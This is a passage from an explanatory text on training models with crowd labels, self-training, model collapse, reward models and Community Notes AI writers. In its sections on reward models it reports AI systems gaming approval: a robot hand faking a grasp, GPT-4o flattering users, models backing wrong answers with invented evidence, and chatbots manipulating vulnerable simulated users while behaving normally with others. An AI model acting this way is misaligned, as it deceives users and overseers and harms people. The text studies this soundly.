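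The proof assumes that contributors care only about money and effort, and that they know how often the model is wrong. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on a survey dataset and a protein dataset by simulating contributors who behave this way. In the survey example, combining the bonuses with a careful choice of items cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the same statistical precision. No real person took part, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to the bonuses.

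Beck and colleagues offered real people a bonus, £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, and it had no consistent effect. This did not test Yin and colleagues' scheme, because the bonus rewarded overall accuracy and most people had little chance of winning it. Rare mistakes can't explain the failure either, since most of the suggestions that counted were wrong. Beck and colleagues think the participants may already have been doing their best. A bonus can persuade someone to look at the table again, but it won't teach them which emissions the rules include. Clearer instructions or a contributor who knows the subject would probably prevent more errors of that kind than a higher payment.

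## Training a model on its own labels and outputs

Checking a model's proposals costs more per mistake found as the model improves, so a team may decide to stop checking. In *self-training*, a model learns from labels that it, or an earlier version of it, assigned without human review:

1. Train a model on the seed set.
2. Use the model to label the remaining items.
3. Add the labels with the highest confidence scores to the training data.
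4. Train again on the larger set and return to step 2. Stop when few new labels pass the confidence threshold.

Uncertainty sampling asks people to label the cases where the model is least confident. Self-training instead adds the model's most confident labels to the training data without human review. The reserve could label most of its 990,000 photographs this way at almost no cost. But if the model labeled a Grant's gazelle "Thomson's" with 98% confidence, that mistake would enter the training data in the first round. Whether such mistakes spread or disappear depends on what other evidence the method can use to counter them.

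### Starting from two words

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) is the best-known early demonstration. The task was to decide which meaning an ambiguous word has, such as whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky collected 7,538 uses of "plant" and chose one seed word for each meaning. The 82 uses with "life" nearby were labeled as living things and the 106 with "manufacturing" nearby as factories, which left the other 98% unlabeled.

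The program then looked for other clues that separated the two groups and ranked them by the log of the ratio between the two meanings' probabilities. "Animal" indicated living plants, and "employee" indicated factories. The program labelled each use by its single strongest clue, added the confident labels to the training data and searched for clues again. By the end, "plant growth" and a nearby "car" ranked above both seed words.

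Two features helped the program correct its mistakes. If its confidence in a label later fell below the threshold, it removed that label from the training data. It also used the fact that a word rarely changes its meaning within a document. In Yarowsky's data, a repeated word had its document's main meaning 99.8% of the time, so one odd label among several was probably wrong. The program could check only half of the uses this way, because in the other half the word appeared just once in its document.

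Average accuracy over twelve words was 90.6% with two seed words for each word and 94.8% with seeds from dictionary definitions. Adding the document check to the dictionary seeds raised it to 96.5%, compared with 96.1% for a program trained on hand-labelled examples, which didn't use the check. The best self-trained version without the check reached 95.5%, using good clues that a person had picked from a list.

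A poor choice of seed words could still ruin the result. For "sake", which can mean a benefit or a Japanese drink, starting from two seed words gave 59.6% accuracy, while starting from the dictionary seeds gave 95.8%. Always choosing the more common meaning would have given 82.8%.

### Two views of the same item

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, trained two classifiers to find course home pages among 1,051 pages from university computer science departments. One classifier used the words on each page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Both started from the same 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the one page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. Both classifiers then trained on all the labels.

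Multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities gave an error rate of 11.1% when they were trained on only the 12 labelled pages, and 5.0% after co-training. Labelling every page "not a course" would have given an error rate of 22%. Most of the improvement came from the page classifier, whose error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%. The link classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. These are averages over five random splits of one small dataset.

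The method works best when the two views are independent given the true label. The link classifier's mistakes then have no pattern in the pages' words, so they largely average out when the page classifier trains on them. Blum and Mitchell proved that, under this assumption, a weak starting rule and enough unlabelled data can give any desired accuracy for any category that can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples. They also noted that such a strong conclusion is a reason to doubt the assumption.

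The reserve might pair its photographs with sound recordings from the same moment. A zebra half hidden in grass might be easy to identify by sound, and the photograph classifier could then train on its picture, using the sound classifier's label. The recordings wouldn't help with Grant's gazelles, because both classifiers would start from seed labels in which every Grant's gazelle is marked as a Thomson's.

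### When errors shrink and when they grow

More recent methods get a similar benefit from a single view by training the model to give the same answer to slightly altered copies of a picture. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, worked out when this corrects mistakes. Call two photographs neighbours if small changes, such as cropping, can make them nearly identical. Their result has three main conditions:

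- In every species, the starting model has mislabelled fewer than a third of the photographs.
- Within a species, any group of photographs no larger than the mislabelled share has a neighbourhood (the group and its neighbours together) more than three times its size.
- Very few photographs are close to a photograph of another species.

Under these conditions, the mislabelled photographs have many correctly labelled neighbours. A model that must treat neighbours alike can't fit both sets of labels, and it makes fewer compromises by giving up the wrong ones. If c is the factor by which neighbourhoods expand and μ is the share of photographs too close to another species, then

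new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, an error rate of 10% falls to at most 5.2% in one round. The first condition also explains why Grant's gazelles stay mislabelled. The starting model gets all of them wrong, so they have no correctly labelled neighbours of their own species.

The bound covers one round, but it suggests a simple model of many rounds:

next error = a × current error + b

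Here a is how strongly existing mistakes carry over into the next model, and b is the error each round adds regardless of label quality. If a is less than 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a). If a is 1 or more and b is above zero, the error keeps growing.

| Start | a | b | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% | Settles at 2% |
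| 1% | 0.4 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% | Settles at 2% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% | Grows steadily |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.0% | 13.0% | 16.6% | 20.9% | Grows faster each round |

In the second row, self-training makes a good model worse. The calculation is simplified, since a and b aren't constant in real systems and an error rate can't pass 100%, but it shows how much a little human correction can achieve. If people fix a quarter of the errors before each round of training, a in the last row falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and the error stays at 10% instead of growing. If they fix half, the error settles at 2.5%.

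### Semantic drift

*Semantic drift* is the gradual change in a category's meaning as it takes in wrong members. *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that collects city names. It starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino, and learns that cities appear in phrases like "mayor of X" and "live in X". The second phrase brings in San Francisco and Austin, but also "denial". From "denial" it learns the phrase "traits such as X", which adds "anxiety" and "selfishness" to the list of cities.

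The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) began running at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. It was meant to collect facts from 500 million web pages, day and night, and to get better at it. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version, which had 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. Each category and relation started with 10 to 15 examples.

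NELL's design applied the idea of independent views on a large scale. One component learned phrases from running text, another learned from lists and tables on web pages, a third used the form of words, such as their endings, and a fourth inferred new facts from old ones. NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 90% or if several components proposed it. It also rejected contradictions, so nothing could be both a city and an emotion. In a separate test that Mitchell and colleagues report, 41% of the category members were correct when the program learned from text alone, 59% from page structure alone, and 90% when it combined the two and applied these constraints.

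The safeguards slowed the drift without stopping it. After 67 days and 66 rounds, NELL had accepted 242,453 facts, which Carlson and colleagues called "beliefs". They checked random samples from three periods:

| Rounds | New beliefs | Correct overall | Correct for vertebrates | Correct for card games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 100% | 20% |
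| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 96% | 0% |

The fall from 90% to 57% is too large to be due to chance, even though each overall figure comes from only 100 beliefs. Part of the decline occurred because NELL found the easy facts first, and drift explains some of the rest. In the card games category, spam from gambling websites produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The category gained 2,472 members in the last period, more than twice as many as in the first two periods combined.

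NELL's most famous mistake involved cookies. "Cookies" correctly belonged to the baked goods category, but on the web the word often means the small files that websites store on a computer. From sentences about those files, the text component learned the phrase "X are enabled in", which led it to classify "persistent cookies" as baked goods. The component that looked at word forms did the same because the term ended in "cookies", and NELL counted the matching results as confirmation. Mitchell spoke of an "avalanche of mistakes", and NELL soon inferred that people could delete pastries, according to Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010).

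### What a little correction achieved

During the first 66 rounds, people did little more than approve or reject NELL's inference rules. From round 100, the team reviewed the knowledge itself every ten rounds. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL* describes this as a few minutes' work every two weeks. Mitchell and colleagues report five minutes for each category or relation, which would come to about 15 hours for all 182.

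At round 100, three quarters of the categories and relations needed little or no correction, but the other 45 needed a lot. The "emotions" category had grown to 2,636 members. Its earliest members included shame and guilt, but recent additions included "policy relevance" and "practical assistance". One of the phrases NELL now used to find emotions was "browser with JavaScript X". For the worst cases, the team deleted everything added after a certain round and labelled some examples of what didn't belong.

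A chart in the talk gives the precision of the whole collection, meaning the share of its beliefs that were correct, at four successive points in 2010: 90%, 75%, 71% and 87%. Precision seems to have recovered after the corrections began, but deleting thousands of wrong entries would raise it even if NELL learned no better afterwards. The team had no second copy running without corrections for comparison.

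Later results suggest that the benefit lasted. In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018) retrained versions of NELL from twelve points between 2010 and 2016, checked about 11,000 of the resulting predictions by hand, and found that accuracy rose over time. Over the first 802 rounds people had supplied 85,088 corrections, or 2.4 a month for each category or relation, and the number fell as accuracy rose. The researchers had also kept adding new learning methods, so the corrections alone can't explain the improvement. By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million beliefs, but only 3% of them were high-confidence.

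Some of NELL's errors survived years of correction. It classified phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", with high confidence as positions in sports teams. Its consistency checks couldn't expose the mistake because nothing else in its knowledge base contradicted it.

### Refitting a bell curve

NELL added labels to text that people had written, whereas a *generative model* produces new text or pictures, which can become training data for its successor. Models trained this way can get worse over several generations, which is usually called *model collapse*. A bell curve is enough to show how this happens.

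Suppose a program calculates the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the measured heights of 100 zebras. It then generates 100 heights from a bell curve with that mean and variance, discards the real measurements, and fits a new curve to the generated ones. It keeps repeating this, each time fitting a curve to heights generated from the previous one.

Each fit loses a little variance. Let n be the number of samples, μ and σ² the true mean and variance, and x̄ the mean of the samples. Then

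Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the left side equals nσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of n samples has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term. The maximum-likelihood estimate divides the middle term by n, so its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance. The sample mean is always slightly closer to the samples than the true mean is, so measuring from it makes the samples look less spread out than they should.

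After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × σ². With 100 samples and 100 rounds, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull this average up, and in a typical run only about 13% remains. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance at σ², but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of the original.

Unusual cases disappear first. Originally, 4.6% of zebras are more than two standard deviations from the mean height. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, the program generates a zebra that far from the mean only 0.1% of the time. Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 samples a round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99% of the original.

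### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem of model collapse widely known in 2024. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises their result as showing that training generative models indiscriminately on generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that collapse can be avoided if the generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them.

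The bell curve example shows why accumulation helps. If the program keeps all the data, the newest batch makes up half of it in the second round, a third in the next, then a quarter. Each batch's contribution to the loss of variance is proportional to the square of its share when added, so starting from n real measurements, the total expected loss is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/n of the original variance. The sum in brackets is always less than 2, so with 100 real measurements the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, however many rounds follow. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a general version of this result.

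If nobody adds new real data, however, the error never goes away, because 100 measurements contain limited information. Turgeman and Tirer also studied batches that mix real and generated data which the program can't tell apart. This is realistic for web data, and also for crowd data, since some contributors secretly submit AI text. They found that the estimates converge on the truth if and only if a particular sum grows without limit as rounds are added. Each round contributes the real share of its batch multiplied by the batch's share of all the data so far. Any fixed share of real data in the batches, even 1%, is enough for the estimates to converge.

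Convergence can still be very slow. When less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, but above half it falls more slowly. If batches are equal in size and 90% generated, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when all the data is real.

Other recent work is less reassuring. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) argues that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), generators of the kind used for images were trained on simple artificial data and moved steadily away from the true distribution when only a tenth of each round's data was fresh. Their samples spread out, so collapse doesn't always narrow the distribution. *Recursively Trained Diffusion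 Models* (2026) shows that truncation, an approximation these generators use, causes drift even without a shortage of samples.

Much of the disagreement comes from different set-ups and definitions. The two diffusion studies train each model on fresh data and the latest model's output, and drop older data. Turgeman and Tirer keep all the data, and count collapse as avoided if the estimates eventually reach the truth. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies the term to any model that does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the program with 90% generated data has collapsed, even though it will eventually converge. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a third usage, in which the model has become useless.

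The theory suggests that a team should keep its original human data and continue collecting more. Commercial models have improved greatly while generated text has spread across the web, which fits the idea that adding generated text to human data is fairly safe. This isn't a clean test, because developers also change many other things between versions.

### When people choose which outputs survive

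People usually filter the generated data that reach the web, for example by posting only the pictures they like, so the next model learns from a selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop that trains only on selected outputs. It proves that the average score people would give the outputs rises to its maximum, while the variance of the scores falls to zero. Selection therefore adds new information about what people want, which plain self-training lacks, but it also removes variety.

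Suppose a generator draws zebras and lions equally often. People see two pictures at a time and keep one, and when the animals differ, they keep the zebra 60% of the time. If p is the share of zebras now, the share among the pictures they keep is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first round raises the zebras' share of the pictures from 50% to 55%. If each new model reproduces the selected mix exactly, that share reaches 89% after ten rounds and about 99% after twenty, even though people's preference for zebras over lions stays at 60 to 40 throughout.

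*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the same pattern in an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Aeroplanes were the preferred class, and each retrained model produced more of them. The paper also finds that mixing in a limited amount of real data doesn't protect against malicious users who select outputs to push the model in the wrong direction.

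Tastes can also change, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people come to like what they see often. Under this assumption, a model repeatedly trained only on selected outputs ends up producing a single kind of output, and an early advantage can decide which kind. Adding enough reference data from outside the loop leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. That outcome depends on the reference data, and the paper proposes a method for choosing the data to steer it. Whoever chooses the data therefore has a large influence on what the model produces and what its users come to prefer.

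## Learning from ratings and comparisons

A *reward model* trains on people's ratings or comparisons to predict which output they would prefer. It can then score millions of outputs that nobody has looked at, whereas a person's choice of which of two pictures to keep affects only those two. Developers use the model's scores to train a chatbot to write responses that people should like.

### From comparisons to scores

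Contributors often compare two responses instead of marking each one, because two people who agree about which is better may still give it 6 and 9 out of ten. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

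where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. Suppose a user asks what can replace eggs in a cake. Response A lists three substitutes with amounts and scores 2.0. Response B only suggests leaving the eggs out and scores 0.5. Then exp(−1.5) is 0.22, and the formula predicts that 82% of people will prefer A. If response C scores 1.5 points less than B, the formula also predicts that 95% would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them.

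The reward model's scores start out poor, and training adjusts them after each comparison. Suppose the model gives A a 0.82 probability of being chosen over B. If a contributor picks A, training widens the gap between their scores in proportion to 0.18, the probability the model gave B. If the contributor picks B, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.82. These adjustments balance when 82 people in 100 choose A.

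A single scale can't represent a real division of opinion. If 60% of people choose A over B, the scores of A and B end up 0.41 points apart, whether everyone finds the choice difficult or two groups, perhaps in different countries, firmly disagree.

### From video clips to chatbots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that a program could learn from comparisons to do something nobody knew how to specify in code. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned only to appear to grasp it, which was enough for people to choose its clips.

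Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was more than a hundred times smaller.

Developers now combine many signals. They don't need a reward model where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. For other tasks, an AI model may compare responses or grade them against a written list of criteria, like those specialists write for Mercor. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals for whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules, and popular with users. *Inside 'Project Lily'*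 (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors still rate responses, including responses to real users' prompts.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates people's preferences. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further training against it raises the predicted rating but lowers real quality. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against each small model, and measured the results with the large one.

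Gao and colleagues optimised for the reward model's score in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They measured how far each method moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the original to write each response. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

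If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α sets how much quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce it. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 1,000 responses raises true quality by 1.25 points, but picking the best of 60,000 raises it by only 1.16. Quality peaks at about 1,400 responses, while the predicted rating keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

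Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in this experiment it worked no better than stopping training early.

For quality to fall, the reward model must do worse on the new responses than on the ones it trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher. The language model then learns to write answers far longer than any that contributors compared, a distribution shift caused by the optimisation itself, and the extra length makes them worse. Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the sum of true quality and equally variable bell-curve noise, half of any increase in the score is, on average,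 a real improvement, so quality keeps rising.

### Fresh comparisons and newer measurements

One remedy is to collect comparisons of the new responses in every round and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies if k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d. Each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

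d × (α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the gain from the fresh comparisons. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69βd. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the responses. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

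Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a bell curve, they prove that the average improvement can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, allowing the language model to move further is useless without more comparisons, and more comparisons help slowly. Going from 1,000 to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so the limit rises by only about 40%.

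They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the predicted square-root-of-log pattern explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. The proof assumes that the team picks the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, so it doesn't apply to a team that uses each round's results to decide what to compare next.

These experiments all used a model as the judge, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its labels. They do not cover cases where the people supplying the labels reward the wrong thing.

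### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and the withdrawal took about 24 hours.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check, though each change had looked beneficial alone. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

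A small change in the weights can reverse which response wins. Suppose an honest response scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest response wins by 0.84 to 0.74. At 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.78 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published neither its weights nor an experiment that removed the thumbs-up data alone. Its account indicates that the data probably contributed to the problem, but not how much.

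OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they used similar evidence. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for flattery and to let such concerns block a release. According to Cox, the contractors who rate ChatGPT's responses now train it to be less flattering. They may notice flattery more easily than users do because it isn't directed at them.

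### Training that makes mistakes harder to see

People can also approve a bad response because they can't tell it is bad. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages or its solutions to programming problems. Training the models for approval made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

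Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. The models had only about seven billion parameters, and people with more time or better tools would probably have caught more of the mistakes. But paid contributors often work under time pressure too, and a reward model trained on their approvals will score such answers highly.

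Williams and colleagues, also in 2024, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking help. The chatbots learned to manipulate users to get good ratings, for example by encouraging a drug user to relapse. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward such behaviour, the chatbots learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. A test of 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of that 2%. Adding safety training, or using another AI model to filter the training data, helped in some cases but produced subtler manipulation in others.

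All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful responses. The study shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such users, but it doesn't measure how many exist in reality or how often they would press thumbs-up.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Companies rarely publish the ratings they train on, but the social network X releases those from Community Notes, its fact-checking programme, along with the notes and the scoring code. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

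The scoring model counts the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each rating as

μ + u + h + f × g

Here μ is a baseline, u is how generous this person's ratings usually are, h is the note's helpfulness, f is the person's viewpoint and g is the note's slant. Fitting the formula to all the ratings gives values for all five. The model estimates f from who has tended to agree with whom, without anyone labelling people as left-wing or right-wing. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that f nevertheless closely matches political leaning.

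Suppose 80 people with f = −1 and 20 with f = +1 rate two notes, and that μ is 0.2 and u is zero for everyone:

| | Helpful among the 80 | Helpful among the 20 | Helpful overall | Slant g | Helpfulness h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95% | 15% | 79% | −0.40 | 0.35 |
| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

Note 1 would win a vote, but its slant accounts for much of its support. Under the algorithm's basic threshold of 0.40 for h, only note 2 would get "Helpful" status and appear under the post. A reward model trained on a single scale would score note 1 higher.

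The fitting procedure also pulls h towards zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome this. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that about 88% of all notes still need more ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years.

### AI writers that learn from the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI models write notes, having only people rate them, and training the AI writers on those ratings. An earlier system, Supernotes, used predicted ratings to choose between notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a language model combined existing notes into several candidates, and a simulated jury of varied raters picked one. People rated the chosen notes as more helpful than the best human notes.

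X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to a count in the Columbia Journalism Review. By May 2026, eight accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. DiResta reports that X itself ran most of this activity. In September 2026, X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes.

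Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe X's system, which uses ratings at almost every step:

1. A classifier trained on past results predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note.
2. Two versions of X's Grok model, one of them trained on what people have found helpful before, each draft up to three notes. Another model picks the best from each.
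3. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. One compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
4. Once a note is public to raters, a model checks the new ratings every minute and deletes the note if it is likely to fail.

In June 2026, the system produced about 240,000 drafts, submitted notes about 40,000 times and reached Helpful status about 3,600 times, so the notes that reached that status were heavily selected for approval. Since real people rate every note before it appears, the system can't succeed just by exploiting mistakes in a reward model. The ratings protect less against the problem Wen and colleagues found, where an answer persuades people without being right.

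### Are the AI notes better?

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes became Helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. This simple comparison doesn't account for the fact that AI writers choose from posts users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

Li and Bakker avoided part of this problem by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The result was reversed, as 13.1% of AI notes became Helpful, compared with 18.0% of human notes. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

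When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Among people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note won 54.4% of the rest, a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.178 points. The AI notes did better with raters on the left, in the centre and on the right, with the smallest advantage on the right. Raters more often praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but also more often called the notes unnecessary, frequently because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

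This is fairly good evidence that people like the AI notes at least as much as human ones, but weaker evidence that the notes are true. Li and Bakker found that the AI cited somewhat more reliable sources, but they did not check each claim. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that judged 97% of a sample of notes on Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study was done before AI writers joined.

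A note can also fail without being wrong. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none won enough agreement to appear. Training an AI writer on these results could steer it away from the most divisive claims. X's classifier already filters out 83% of the posts in its largest feed. The feed includes 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote a Helpful note before this step, and 55.8% after it.

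### What happens to human participation

Miller and colleagues present AI note writing as an addition to human work. The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86.0% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

Yet people seem to be writing fewer Helpful notes. For every 100 Helpful notes before AI writers were introduced, there were 186 a year later. If X's accounts wrote 55% of those, everyone else wrote about 84, including some by other AI writers. The data don't show why. Miller and colleagues suggest that people may see a good AI note and decide not to write another. People may also be losing interest, or may never have seen some of the posts.

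The AI writers still depend on people to rate their notes, and X tries to use those ratings sparingly. X's notes made up 41% of all those proposed in June but received only 22% of the ratings, partly because the system deletes likely failures early. DiResta calculates that about 9% of X's notes become Helpful when deleted notes are included, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

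In February 2026 X introduced "collaborative notes", which an AI drafts and then revises using people's ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The last version of a note was usually more helpful than the first, and corrections to a note's main claim were among the most useful suggestions. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

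Too few people were rating the collaborative notes. The median was five raters across all versions of a note, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. Most participants were experienced volunteers, and about 5% of the suggestions objected to the use of AI. Each revision also starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second. De and colleagues propose carrying ratings forward, using the people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters' opinions would have changed.

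## Learning from judgements of moral scenarios

Unlike ratings, which record what people like, moral judgements are about what people ought to do. A contributor who says that it was wrong to keep the cash from a found wallet may be mistaken, since other people can disagree and give reasons, but there is no agreed answer to check against. A team can therefore measure how well a model matches its contributors, but has no accepted way to measure whether the contributors are right.

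A team collecting moral judgements can't rank contributors by accuracy, as it could for a task like sorting photographs. If different groups would answer differently, the team's choice of contributors partly determines the answer it gets.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, collected such judgements. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked the outcome they preferred. A group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog.

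Visitors answered 13 dilemmas in a session: two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives, and one that was completely random. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

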